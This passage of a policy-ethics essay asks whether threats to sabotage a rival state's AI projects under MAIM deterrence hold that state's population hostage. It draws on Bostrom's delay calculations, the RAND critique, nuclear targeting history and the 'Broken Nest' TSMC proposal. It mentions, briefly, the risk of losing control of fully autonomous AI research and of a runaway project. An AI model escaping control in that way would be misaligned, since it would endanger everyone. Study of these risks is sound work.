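Even taken at face value, the declaration supports only part of China's objection. It refers to equality of opportunity for development, which is not a right to equal technology or to a leading position. It requires that people take part freely in development and share fairly in the benefits, so it offers little protection to a project whose gains would go mostly to the army. It also excludes any right to activities "aimed at" violating human rights. This would rule out an attempt to subjugate other countries, but may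 not rule out a project that is meant to produce growth and is dangerous by accident. A rival could answer that its own people's development is also at risk, and that the declaration treats international peace and security as essential to development.

The declaration asks for special efforts for developing countries. *《发展权的中国实践与全球愿景》智库报告* (China Foundation for Human Rights Development, 2026) describes China as the largest developing country and ranks subsistence and development as the primary human rights. But China can design chips and train its own models, and countries that can do neither have a stronger claim to help. If the great powers restrict chips to hold each other back, these countries could lose access as well. Leaders discussed unequal access to AI at the declaration's anniversary meeting, according to allAfrica (2026).

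### Cures that would come late

Some people expect advanced AI to bring benefits so large that lost income or standing would seem trivial in comparison. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Yet in the same essay he recommends that a coalition of democracies delay its adversaries' access to chips, then offer to share the benefits with countries that support it. Amodei evidently thinks slowing a rival down can be justified even when so much is at stake for its people.

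In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures the harm of delaying superintelligence in lives lost. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them, including aging. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will kill the patient if they wait too long.

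His simplest model concerns only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone. Launching then increases life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 percent.

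These limits come from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, but sabotage usually causes a delay. In Bostrom's later models, safety research reduces the danger over time. The best delay in most of them is no more than a few years, and the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. During that pause, researchers can study the actual system.

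The same figures give a rough test for sabotage that sets a project back by a year. Suppose that launching now would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that one person in forty dies during the year of waiting. If y is the risk after the delay, waiting increases life expectancy only if

1 + 0.975 × (1 − y) × 1,400 > 0.80 × 1,400

so y must be below about 18 percent. A year of serious safety research might achieve that. Engineers who have lost a training run may instead spend the year repeating it, perhaps in secret and in more of a hurry. Bostrom lists similar ways for a pause to backfire, such as driving the work underground or into less cooperative states. The test also leaves out the people who would die if the sabotage started a war.

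Sabotaging one project would probably lead to far fewer than 62 million deaths a year. That figure assumes cures would arrive at once, reach everybody and come only from that project. Trials and manufacturing take time, and if another laboratory were six months behind, disabling the leader would delay the cures by six months at most. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, but one critic in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to quote the paper as a general argument for speed.

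The prospect of late cures seriously challenges the claim that AI deterrence threatens mostly goods. The people who might die waiting already exist, so the non-identity problem does not arise, and they would lose their lives rather than some of their income. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. A foreign government would probably give little thought to such people in the target country.

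But on the counterfactual account, disabling a project harms these people only if the project would have turned out well for them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state lets AI systems do AI research by themselves at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". *Against racing to AGI* concludes that racing is not in the interest even of the country most likely to win. If they are right, a runaway project endangers the citizens of the country that builds it as much as anyone else, and a saboteur who stops it may be saving their lives. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, objects to Bostrom's paper partly because he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He and Bostrom both want people now alive to survive, but they disagree about whether moving quickly makes that more likely.

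The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to risk their own life, but a government that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone on Earth. People in other countries could reasonably refuse that risk even if the odds favored them, and stopping a government from imposing it on them is not like stealing a patient's medicine. But a saboteur also decides for other people, including dying patients who might have wanted to take the risk.

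The target's government would have trouble claiming the full medical benefit while denying the danger, because an AI capable of curing aging within a few years would also be capable of doing enormous damage. A narrower system that designs drugs or reads scans can save lives without being able to build its own successor. If a saboteur left such systems running, patients would keep many of the benefits they could expect soonest. A saboteur that destroyed them too could not claim to have done so to protect those patients from a runaway AI.

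## Whether the population's loss is what does the deterring

A government may restrict trade with a rival to deny it something a policy needs, as when it refuses to sell missile parts to a state that is building missiles. Such sanctions are direct, because they can work even if the rival's leaders never change their minds. Indirect sanctions are meant to do enough economic harm that the rival abandons the policy to get relief. Ordinary people usually suffer that harm, and their government has to weigh the policy against the risk of losing power.

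Strategists would call direct sanctions denial, because they stop a project, and indirect sanctions punishment, because they make the rival choose to give it up. But punishment doesn't have to hurt the public. Freezing a minister's foreign bank account puts pressure on the minister and hardly anyone else. An oil embargo can be both denial and punishment, because it can stop a country's tanks and leave its people without heating.

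### The lever test

One way to tell whether a threat holds a population hostage is to ask whether it would still deter the government if the people would lose nothing when it was carried out. If it would, their actual losses are a side effect, and the threatener has to show that those losses are proportionate. If it would not, the prospect of their loss is what deters the government, and the objections to holding a population hostage apply.

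This test extends the doctrine of double effect from attacks to threats, and an attack can pass the test even if the threat to carry it out fails. Bombing a bridge to stop tanks would work even if no civilians used the bridge. But the threat to bomb it might deter the enemy mainly because a town gets its food across it.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised a well-known difficulty for tests of this kind in 1980. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government doesn't strictly need anyone to die, because it would be enough if the inhabitants seemed dead until the war was over. By that reasoning, even terror bombing would pass the test. The problem is easier to avoid with threats, because a threat works through what the government believes will happen. The test is then whether the threat would still deter a government that believed its people would lose nothing.

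Warren Quinn, in "Actions, Intentions, and Consequences" (1989), explained why it should matter whether harming people is the means to an attacker's goal. A terror bomber benefits from the victims' presence, while someone who destroys a weapons factory would be glad if the neighborhood were empty. Quinn thought that benefiting from people's presence in this way was harder to justify than harming them as a side effect, because it treats them as though they existed for the attacker's purposes.

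A saboteur that needs only for a rival's AI project to fail isn't using the rival's population, even if the rival's government wants AI only to make its people richer. The test can seem to give the wrong answer here, since a threat to disable the project would deter the government only because its people would lose that growth. But the saboteur is in the same position as a shopkeeper who buys a safe. The safe may deter a thief who steals to feed his children and who would not have come if they didn't need food. The shopkeeper still isn't using the children, because she needs her money to stay where it is, whatever happens to them. Whether the saboteur has any right to stop a project meant only to produce growth is a separate question, and the case for self-defense there is weak.

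### From sabotage to threats against ports

Covert sabotage easily passes the lever test. If a saboteur corrupts a training run and nobody outside the laboratory finds out, citizens can't press their government about the loss. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that stealing a model is arguably a kind of sabotage too, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft also passes the test, because the victim's citizens keep the model and everything it can do for them.

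A strike on a data center that only trains models also passes. Any deaths among technicians, or blackouts nearby, are side effects that the attacker must weigh. The answer changes if the attacker chooses the target for its effect on the public. Suppose the attacker could disable the site by destroying either a private substation or a power plant that also serves a city. If it threatens the power plant because a blackout would turn voters against the project, it is using the voters' loss to create political pressure. Its choice between two equally effective targets can be evidence of this motive.

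Threats to assets unrelated to AI, the top rung of the MAIM ladder, almost always rely on the population's loss to deter. Destroying a port, for example, usually doesn't affect a training run. It can only pressure the rival to stop by hurting the people and businesses that use the port. There are a few exceptions, such as a port that handles the project's chips.

States may have a reason to make such threats early. David Abecassis of MIRI points out that the proposal for MAIM is circular. A state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed a line, but it is supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening to attack when the rival crosses the line. Abecassis thinks a state would have to escape this problem by threatening assets that have no clear connection to dangerous AI, and he says that states would have reason to resist "this sort of blackmail". If he is right, a state might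 have to threaten the rival's wider economy before it knew whether there was a dangerous project to stop.

### Why sabotage may deter weakly

Threatening only the AI project avoids the hostage objections, but it may not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a rival that halts its own program suffers "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because it loses the program either way, so it might as well continue. Abecassis adds that sabotage will probably delay a project instead of ending it, and that a state will readily risk a delay if it believes it is competing for world dominance or trying to escape another state's.

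The evidence on how well sabotage would work is thin, but most of it supports the critics. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the precedent for covert sabotage, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. He admits the sample is small, and players in a game may not behave as governments would.

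Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states would dare to attack. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND critique, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

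A little mathematics shows what follows for the population. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the prize at which a nuclear power would be indifferent between striking first and waiting:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can launch them, D is the destruction the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I is the cost of trying. The more destruction the attacker expects, the bigger the prize must be to justify a strike. Under MAD, much of D is the deaths of the attacker's own citizens, so nuclear deterrence gets much of its strength from the population's loss.

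The same formula can describe sabotage if π is the chance that an AI project survives, I is what the project costs, and D is any further loss the saboteur imposes if the project fails. If the threat is against the project alone, D is zero. Suppose success is worth 1,000 to the rival and the project costs 50. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Rival's expected gain from trying, without further losses | Further loss needed to deter it |
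|---|---|---|
| 96% | −10 | None |
| 90% | 50 | About 56 |
| 75% | 200 | About 267 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 |

Near-certain sabotage deters by itself, because the rival would be wasting its money. But if sabotage fails more than one time in twenty, the rival does better by going ahead. If it fails half the time, the saboteur would have to threaten a further loss almost as large as the prize.

A state that threatens only a rival's AI project takes no hostages, but the threat may fail to deter. Threatening the wider economy may work, but only because the rival's people would suffer. Abecassis, arguing on strategic grounds, similarly expects that MAIM would have to rely on attacks on non-AI assets or general hostilities to be potent enough, which would make it more dangerous than a threat of denial.

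The calculation leaves out some factors that could help the saboteur. Abecassis grants that risk-averse leaders might stop even when the odds favor going ahead. The further loss could also fall on the leaders themselves, although they are usually good at protecting their own money.

The formula also assumes that the saboteur can punish only a rival whose project fails. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a state that wins the race to AGI will be too powerful for anyone to retaliate against. James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks decoys, randomization and isolated computer systems would keep a careful state's nuclear weapons safe even from an enemy with AGI. If he is right, the losers could still threaten the winner, but with the old threat to kill its people.

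### Rewards and retaliation

A state can also widen the gap between stopping and being sabotaged by rewarding the rival for stopping. In the last row of the table, where sabotage works half the time, a reward worth 450 would do as much as a penalty of 900. The reward can be smaller because the rival would be sure of getting it, but would suffer the penalty only if the sabotage succeeded. A share in the medical or economic benefits of AI could serve as the reward without making anyone a hostage. However, the rival might take the reward and continue in secret.

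Karl Mueller, who also co-wrote the RAND critique, gives rewards equal standing with denial and punishment in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He considers the problem from the position of the state that might be attacked, and asks how it can prevent attacks on its own AGI projects. Denial here means hiding the project, hardening it or making it easy to restore. It easily passes the lever test because these measures harm nobody. Punishment means retaliating against the attacker, which Mueller points out is hard when the attacker is unknown.

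The retaliation could be economic. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a list of recommendations for American policy, suggests that the United States commit itself to responses such as economic sanctions if a foreign state steals a model or attacks AI infrastructure. If those sanctions were collective, they would put pressure on the attacker's government by harming its population. So a country that threatened only a rival's data center could have its own people's prosperity threatened in return. Even *Against racing to AGI*, which prefers cooperation to deterrence, names severe economic sanctions as a baseline for enforcing an international agreement on AI. The dilemma therefore applies to any scheme that relies on punishment to restrain AI, including schemes other than MAIM.

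### Prevention when deterrence fails

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND objection and reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival decides to race. MAIM is a form of preemption, so a saboteur who stops the project has prevented the danger, whether or not the threat of sabotage deterred anyone. A rival that expects sabotage must also spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it ignores every warning and fortifies its data centers, other states learn something about its intentions.

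Prevention is a good answer to the hostage objections, because a state that can stop a project by itself doesn't need the rival's citizens to suffer or protest. But prevention gives up the main moral advantage of deterrence, which is that a successful threat harms nobody. A state that relies on prevention must do damage, and do it again each time the rival rebuilds. If Abecassis's exercises are any guide, this could go on for years. Every attack would also carry some risk of killing people and starting a war.

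The reply relies on the threat of escalation as well as prevention. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to sabotage in steps that show they are willing to go further, and they write that a rival's refusal to negotiate would justify considering "sober next steps". They do not say what those steps would be, but the top rung of the MAIM ladder includes threats to non-AI assets. If sabotage isn't enough to prevent the project, a state that follows this advice may end up threatening the population's livelihood after all.

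Their most persuasive point is that a threat need not cover all of a rival's AI. They would attach the most severe threats to an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research. A rival that avoided it could keep its other AI projects and the growth they bring, which would work like a reward for stopping. It would then lose much less by complying than from an attack on its whole program, so the RAND comparison would no longer hold.

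It is hard to tell forbidden work from permitted work. Abecassis observes that a model with outstanding programming skills will probably be good at AI research too, even if nobody designed it for that. Engineers may also discover new abilities after training, and foreign spies would know less than the engineers. If the saboteur can't tell which projects are safe to leave alone, it may attack ordinary ones too, and the rival then gains little by complying.

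### The economic weapon between the wars

Governments have targeted economies before in the hope of sparing people. In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder traces modern sanctions to the Allied blockade of the First World War. He puts the deaths from hunger and illness under the blockade at 300,000 to 400,000 in Central Europe and about 500,000 more in the Ottoman provinces of the Middle East. The founders of the League of Nations wanted to use the same power to keep the peace, so Article 16 of its founding treaty, the Covenant, required members to cut off all trade and financial relations with any state that went to war in violation of the treaty.

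Gordon writes in *Chokehold on the World* (The Nation) that the League expected the boycott to make aggressors give in, "but gently, bloodlessly". Woodrow Wilson was more candid when he told an audience in 1919 that a boycott "does not cost a life outside the nation boycotted", which implies that it might cost lives inside.

The League's threat of sanctions clearly relied on the hardship they would cause the population. William Arnold-Forster, who had helped to administer the British blockade and later supported the League, admitted that the blockaders had tried to make their enemies unwilling to bring children into the world. Supporters of Article 16 hoped that the memory of the blockade would be enough to deter aggression, and occasionally it was. Yugoslavia withdrew its troops from Albania in 1921, and Greece withdrew from Bulgaria in 1925, after members of the League raised the possibility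 of sanctions. Nobody had to go hungry, but both were small countries that needed foreign trade and loans. When the League imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935, it left out oil, and Mussolini still conquered Ethiopia.

Targeting the economy spared people when a weak state gave in to the threat or the sanctions were mild, but not when governments applied full pressure, as they had during the war. Mulder also argues that fear of another blockade made Germany, Italy and Japan more aggressive, because they tried to seize land with the food and raw materials they might need. Threatening a rival's chips could similarly encourage the rival to take control of a supply that nobody else can cut off.

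### Soviet recovery as a target

American nuclear planners attempted something similar in the 1970s. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) describes the war plan President Nixon inherited. Its heaviest attacks would have destroyed 70 percent of the urban and industrial sector in the Soviet Union and China. Officials estimated that even after a Soviet first strike, American forces could kill 90 million people, or 40 percent of the Soviet population. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought it "the height of immorality" to have no other option. He also thought such a threat was hard to believe.

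The administration's new policy set a different aim for an all-out war. According to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, large-scale retaliation should destroy the political, economic and military targets most important to the enemy's power and postwar recovery. The group saw this as "a more direct coercive threat to the main power blocs" in the Soviet Union and China. Planning guidance in the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified records, lists targets that include the government's means of political control, the industry the country would need to rebuild, and the forces that could keep order at home.

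Nixon approved the policy in 1974. A draft memorandum to his successor, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *NSDM 242 Targeting Study* (1975), said that earlier plans had targeted the urban labor force to some extent, while the new one removed "population per se" from the target list. It said officials could use this change to "reduce the moral onus associated with US nuclear doctrine", but conceded that "substantial fatalities would still result" unless the Soviets or Chinese evacuated their cities, because people lived next to the targets. It added that the total number of aiming points would probably not change much.

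By the planners' own account, this threat might pass the lever test. They wanted Soviet leaders to fear losing power, and those leaders might have feared it just as much if every citizen had been safe in the countryside. But a country that can't recover can't feed, heat or house its survivors, so a threat to prevent recovery also threatens them.

Even if the deaths were only a side effect, there would have been many. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* reproduces estimates from a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. If Soviet citizens stayed where they were, an attack on nuclear forces and other military targets would kill between 15 and 24 percent of them. Adding economic targets and the population itself would raise the toll to between 40 and 50 percent. Those figures don't show how many deaths the economic targets alone would cause, but the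 study also estimated that an attack on oil refineries with just ten missiles would immediately kill between one million and five million people.

In *The Challenge of Peace*, their 1983 pastoral letter, the American Catholic bishops responded to the Reagan administration's assurance that the United States did not target the Soviet population as such. They noted that the war plan reportedly included 60 military targets in Moscow alone. *Nuclear Deterrence* (1985), an article in *Theological Studies*, quotes their judgment that it would be perverted reasoning to excuse a weapon that "unintentionally" killed a million innocent people who "happened to live near" an important target. The bishops thought leaving civilians off the target list was necessary but not sufficient, because a side effect can be so large that nothing justifies it.

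The bishops nevertheless accepted nuclear deterrence for the time being, on strict conditions that included progress toward disarmament. Critics called this inconsistent. *Nuclear Deterrence* defends the bishops by applying double effect to the threat instead of the attack. The good effect is preventing war, and the bad effect is the risk that somebody launches the missiles by accident or under pressure. On this view, a state may accept that risk for a while if it does not deliberately threaten innocent people. The article assumes that President Carter had by then limited the threat to hostile forces, but his 1980 directive also covered industries that supported the war effort, many of them in cities.

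Aiming at the Soviet economy therefore changed what planners said they intended far more than it changed how many people would die. For AI deterrence, the bishops' argument matters most where data centers stand among homes or hospitals depend on them. A saboteur can't justify the deaths merely by showing that they weren't meant to deter the rival. But the comparison also favors conventional attacks on remote sites, because these needn't destroy everything around the target as nuclear weapons would.

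### A threat to destroy Taiwan's chip factories

The closest precedent to AI deterrence also concerns chips. In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris published "Broken Nest" in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. The paper proposed that the United States and Taiwan deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy the factories of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Taiwan made about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips at the time. McKinney and Harris doubted that American forces could still be sure of defeating an invasion, and they wanted to avoid a war between nuclear powers.

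McKinney and Harris expected the threat to work through China's economy. Without Taiwanese chips, its high-tech industries would stall mid-war, and the losses would continue for years afterward. They thought this would alarm the Communist Party because its legitimacy depends on growth and stability at home. The proposal therefore fails the lever test, because the party would have much less to fear if the Chinese public lost nothing.

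A different version would pass, in which Taiwan plans to disable the factories only to keep an invader from using them, as retreating armies blow up their own fuel depots. That would be denial, and it would serve its purpose even if nobody in China became poorer. It might not require explosives, because foreign suppliers could stop production by refusing to trade. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that TSMC could not make its chips without equipment and materials from abroad.

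Nobody has carried out the threat, so the harm it would do to people is unknown. Destroying a few factories would certainly kill fewer people than a war between the United States and China. McKinney and Harris wanted plans to evacuate the engineers who run the factories, but most Taiwanese would have no such escape and would face an occupation without their most important industry. The loss would also harm people outside the dispute, since hospitals, carmakers and AI companies all over the world use TSMC's chips.

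McKinney and Harris meant to protect Taiwan, but carrying out their threat would harm its people for China's decision. After an American congressman mentioned the idea in 2023, Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the island's armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up its factories.
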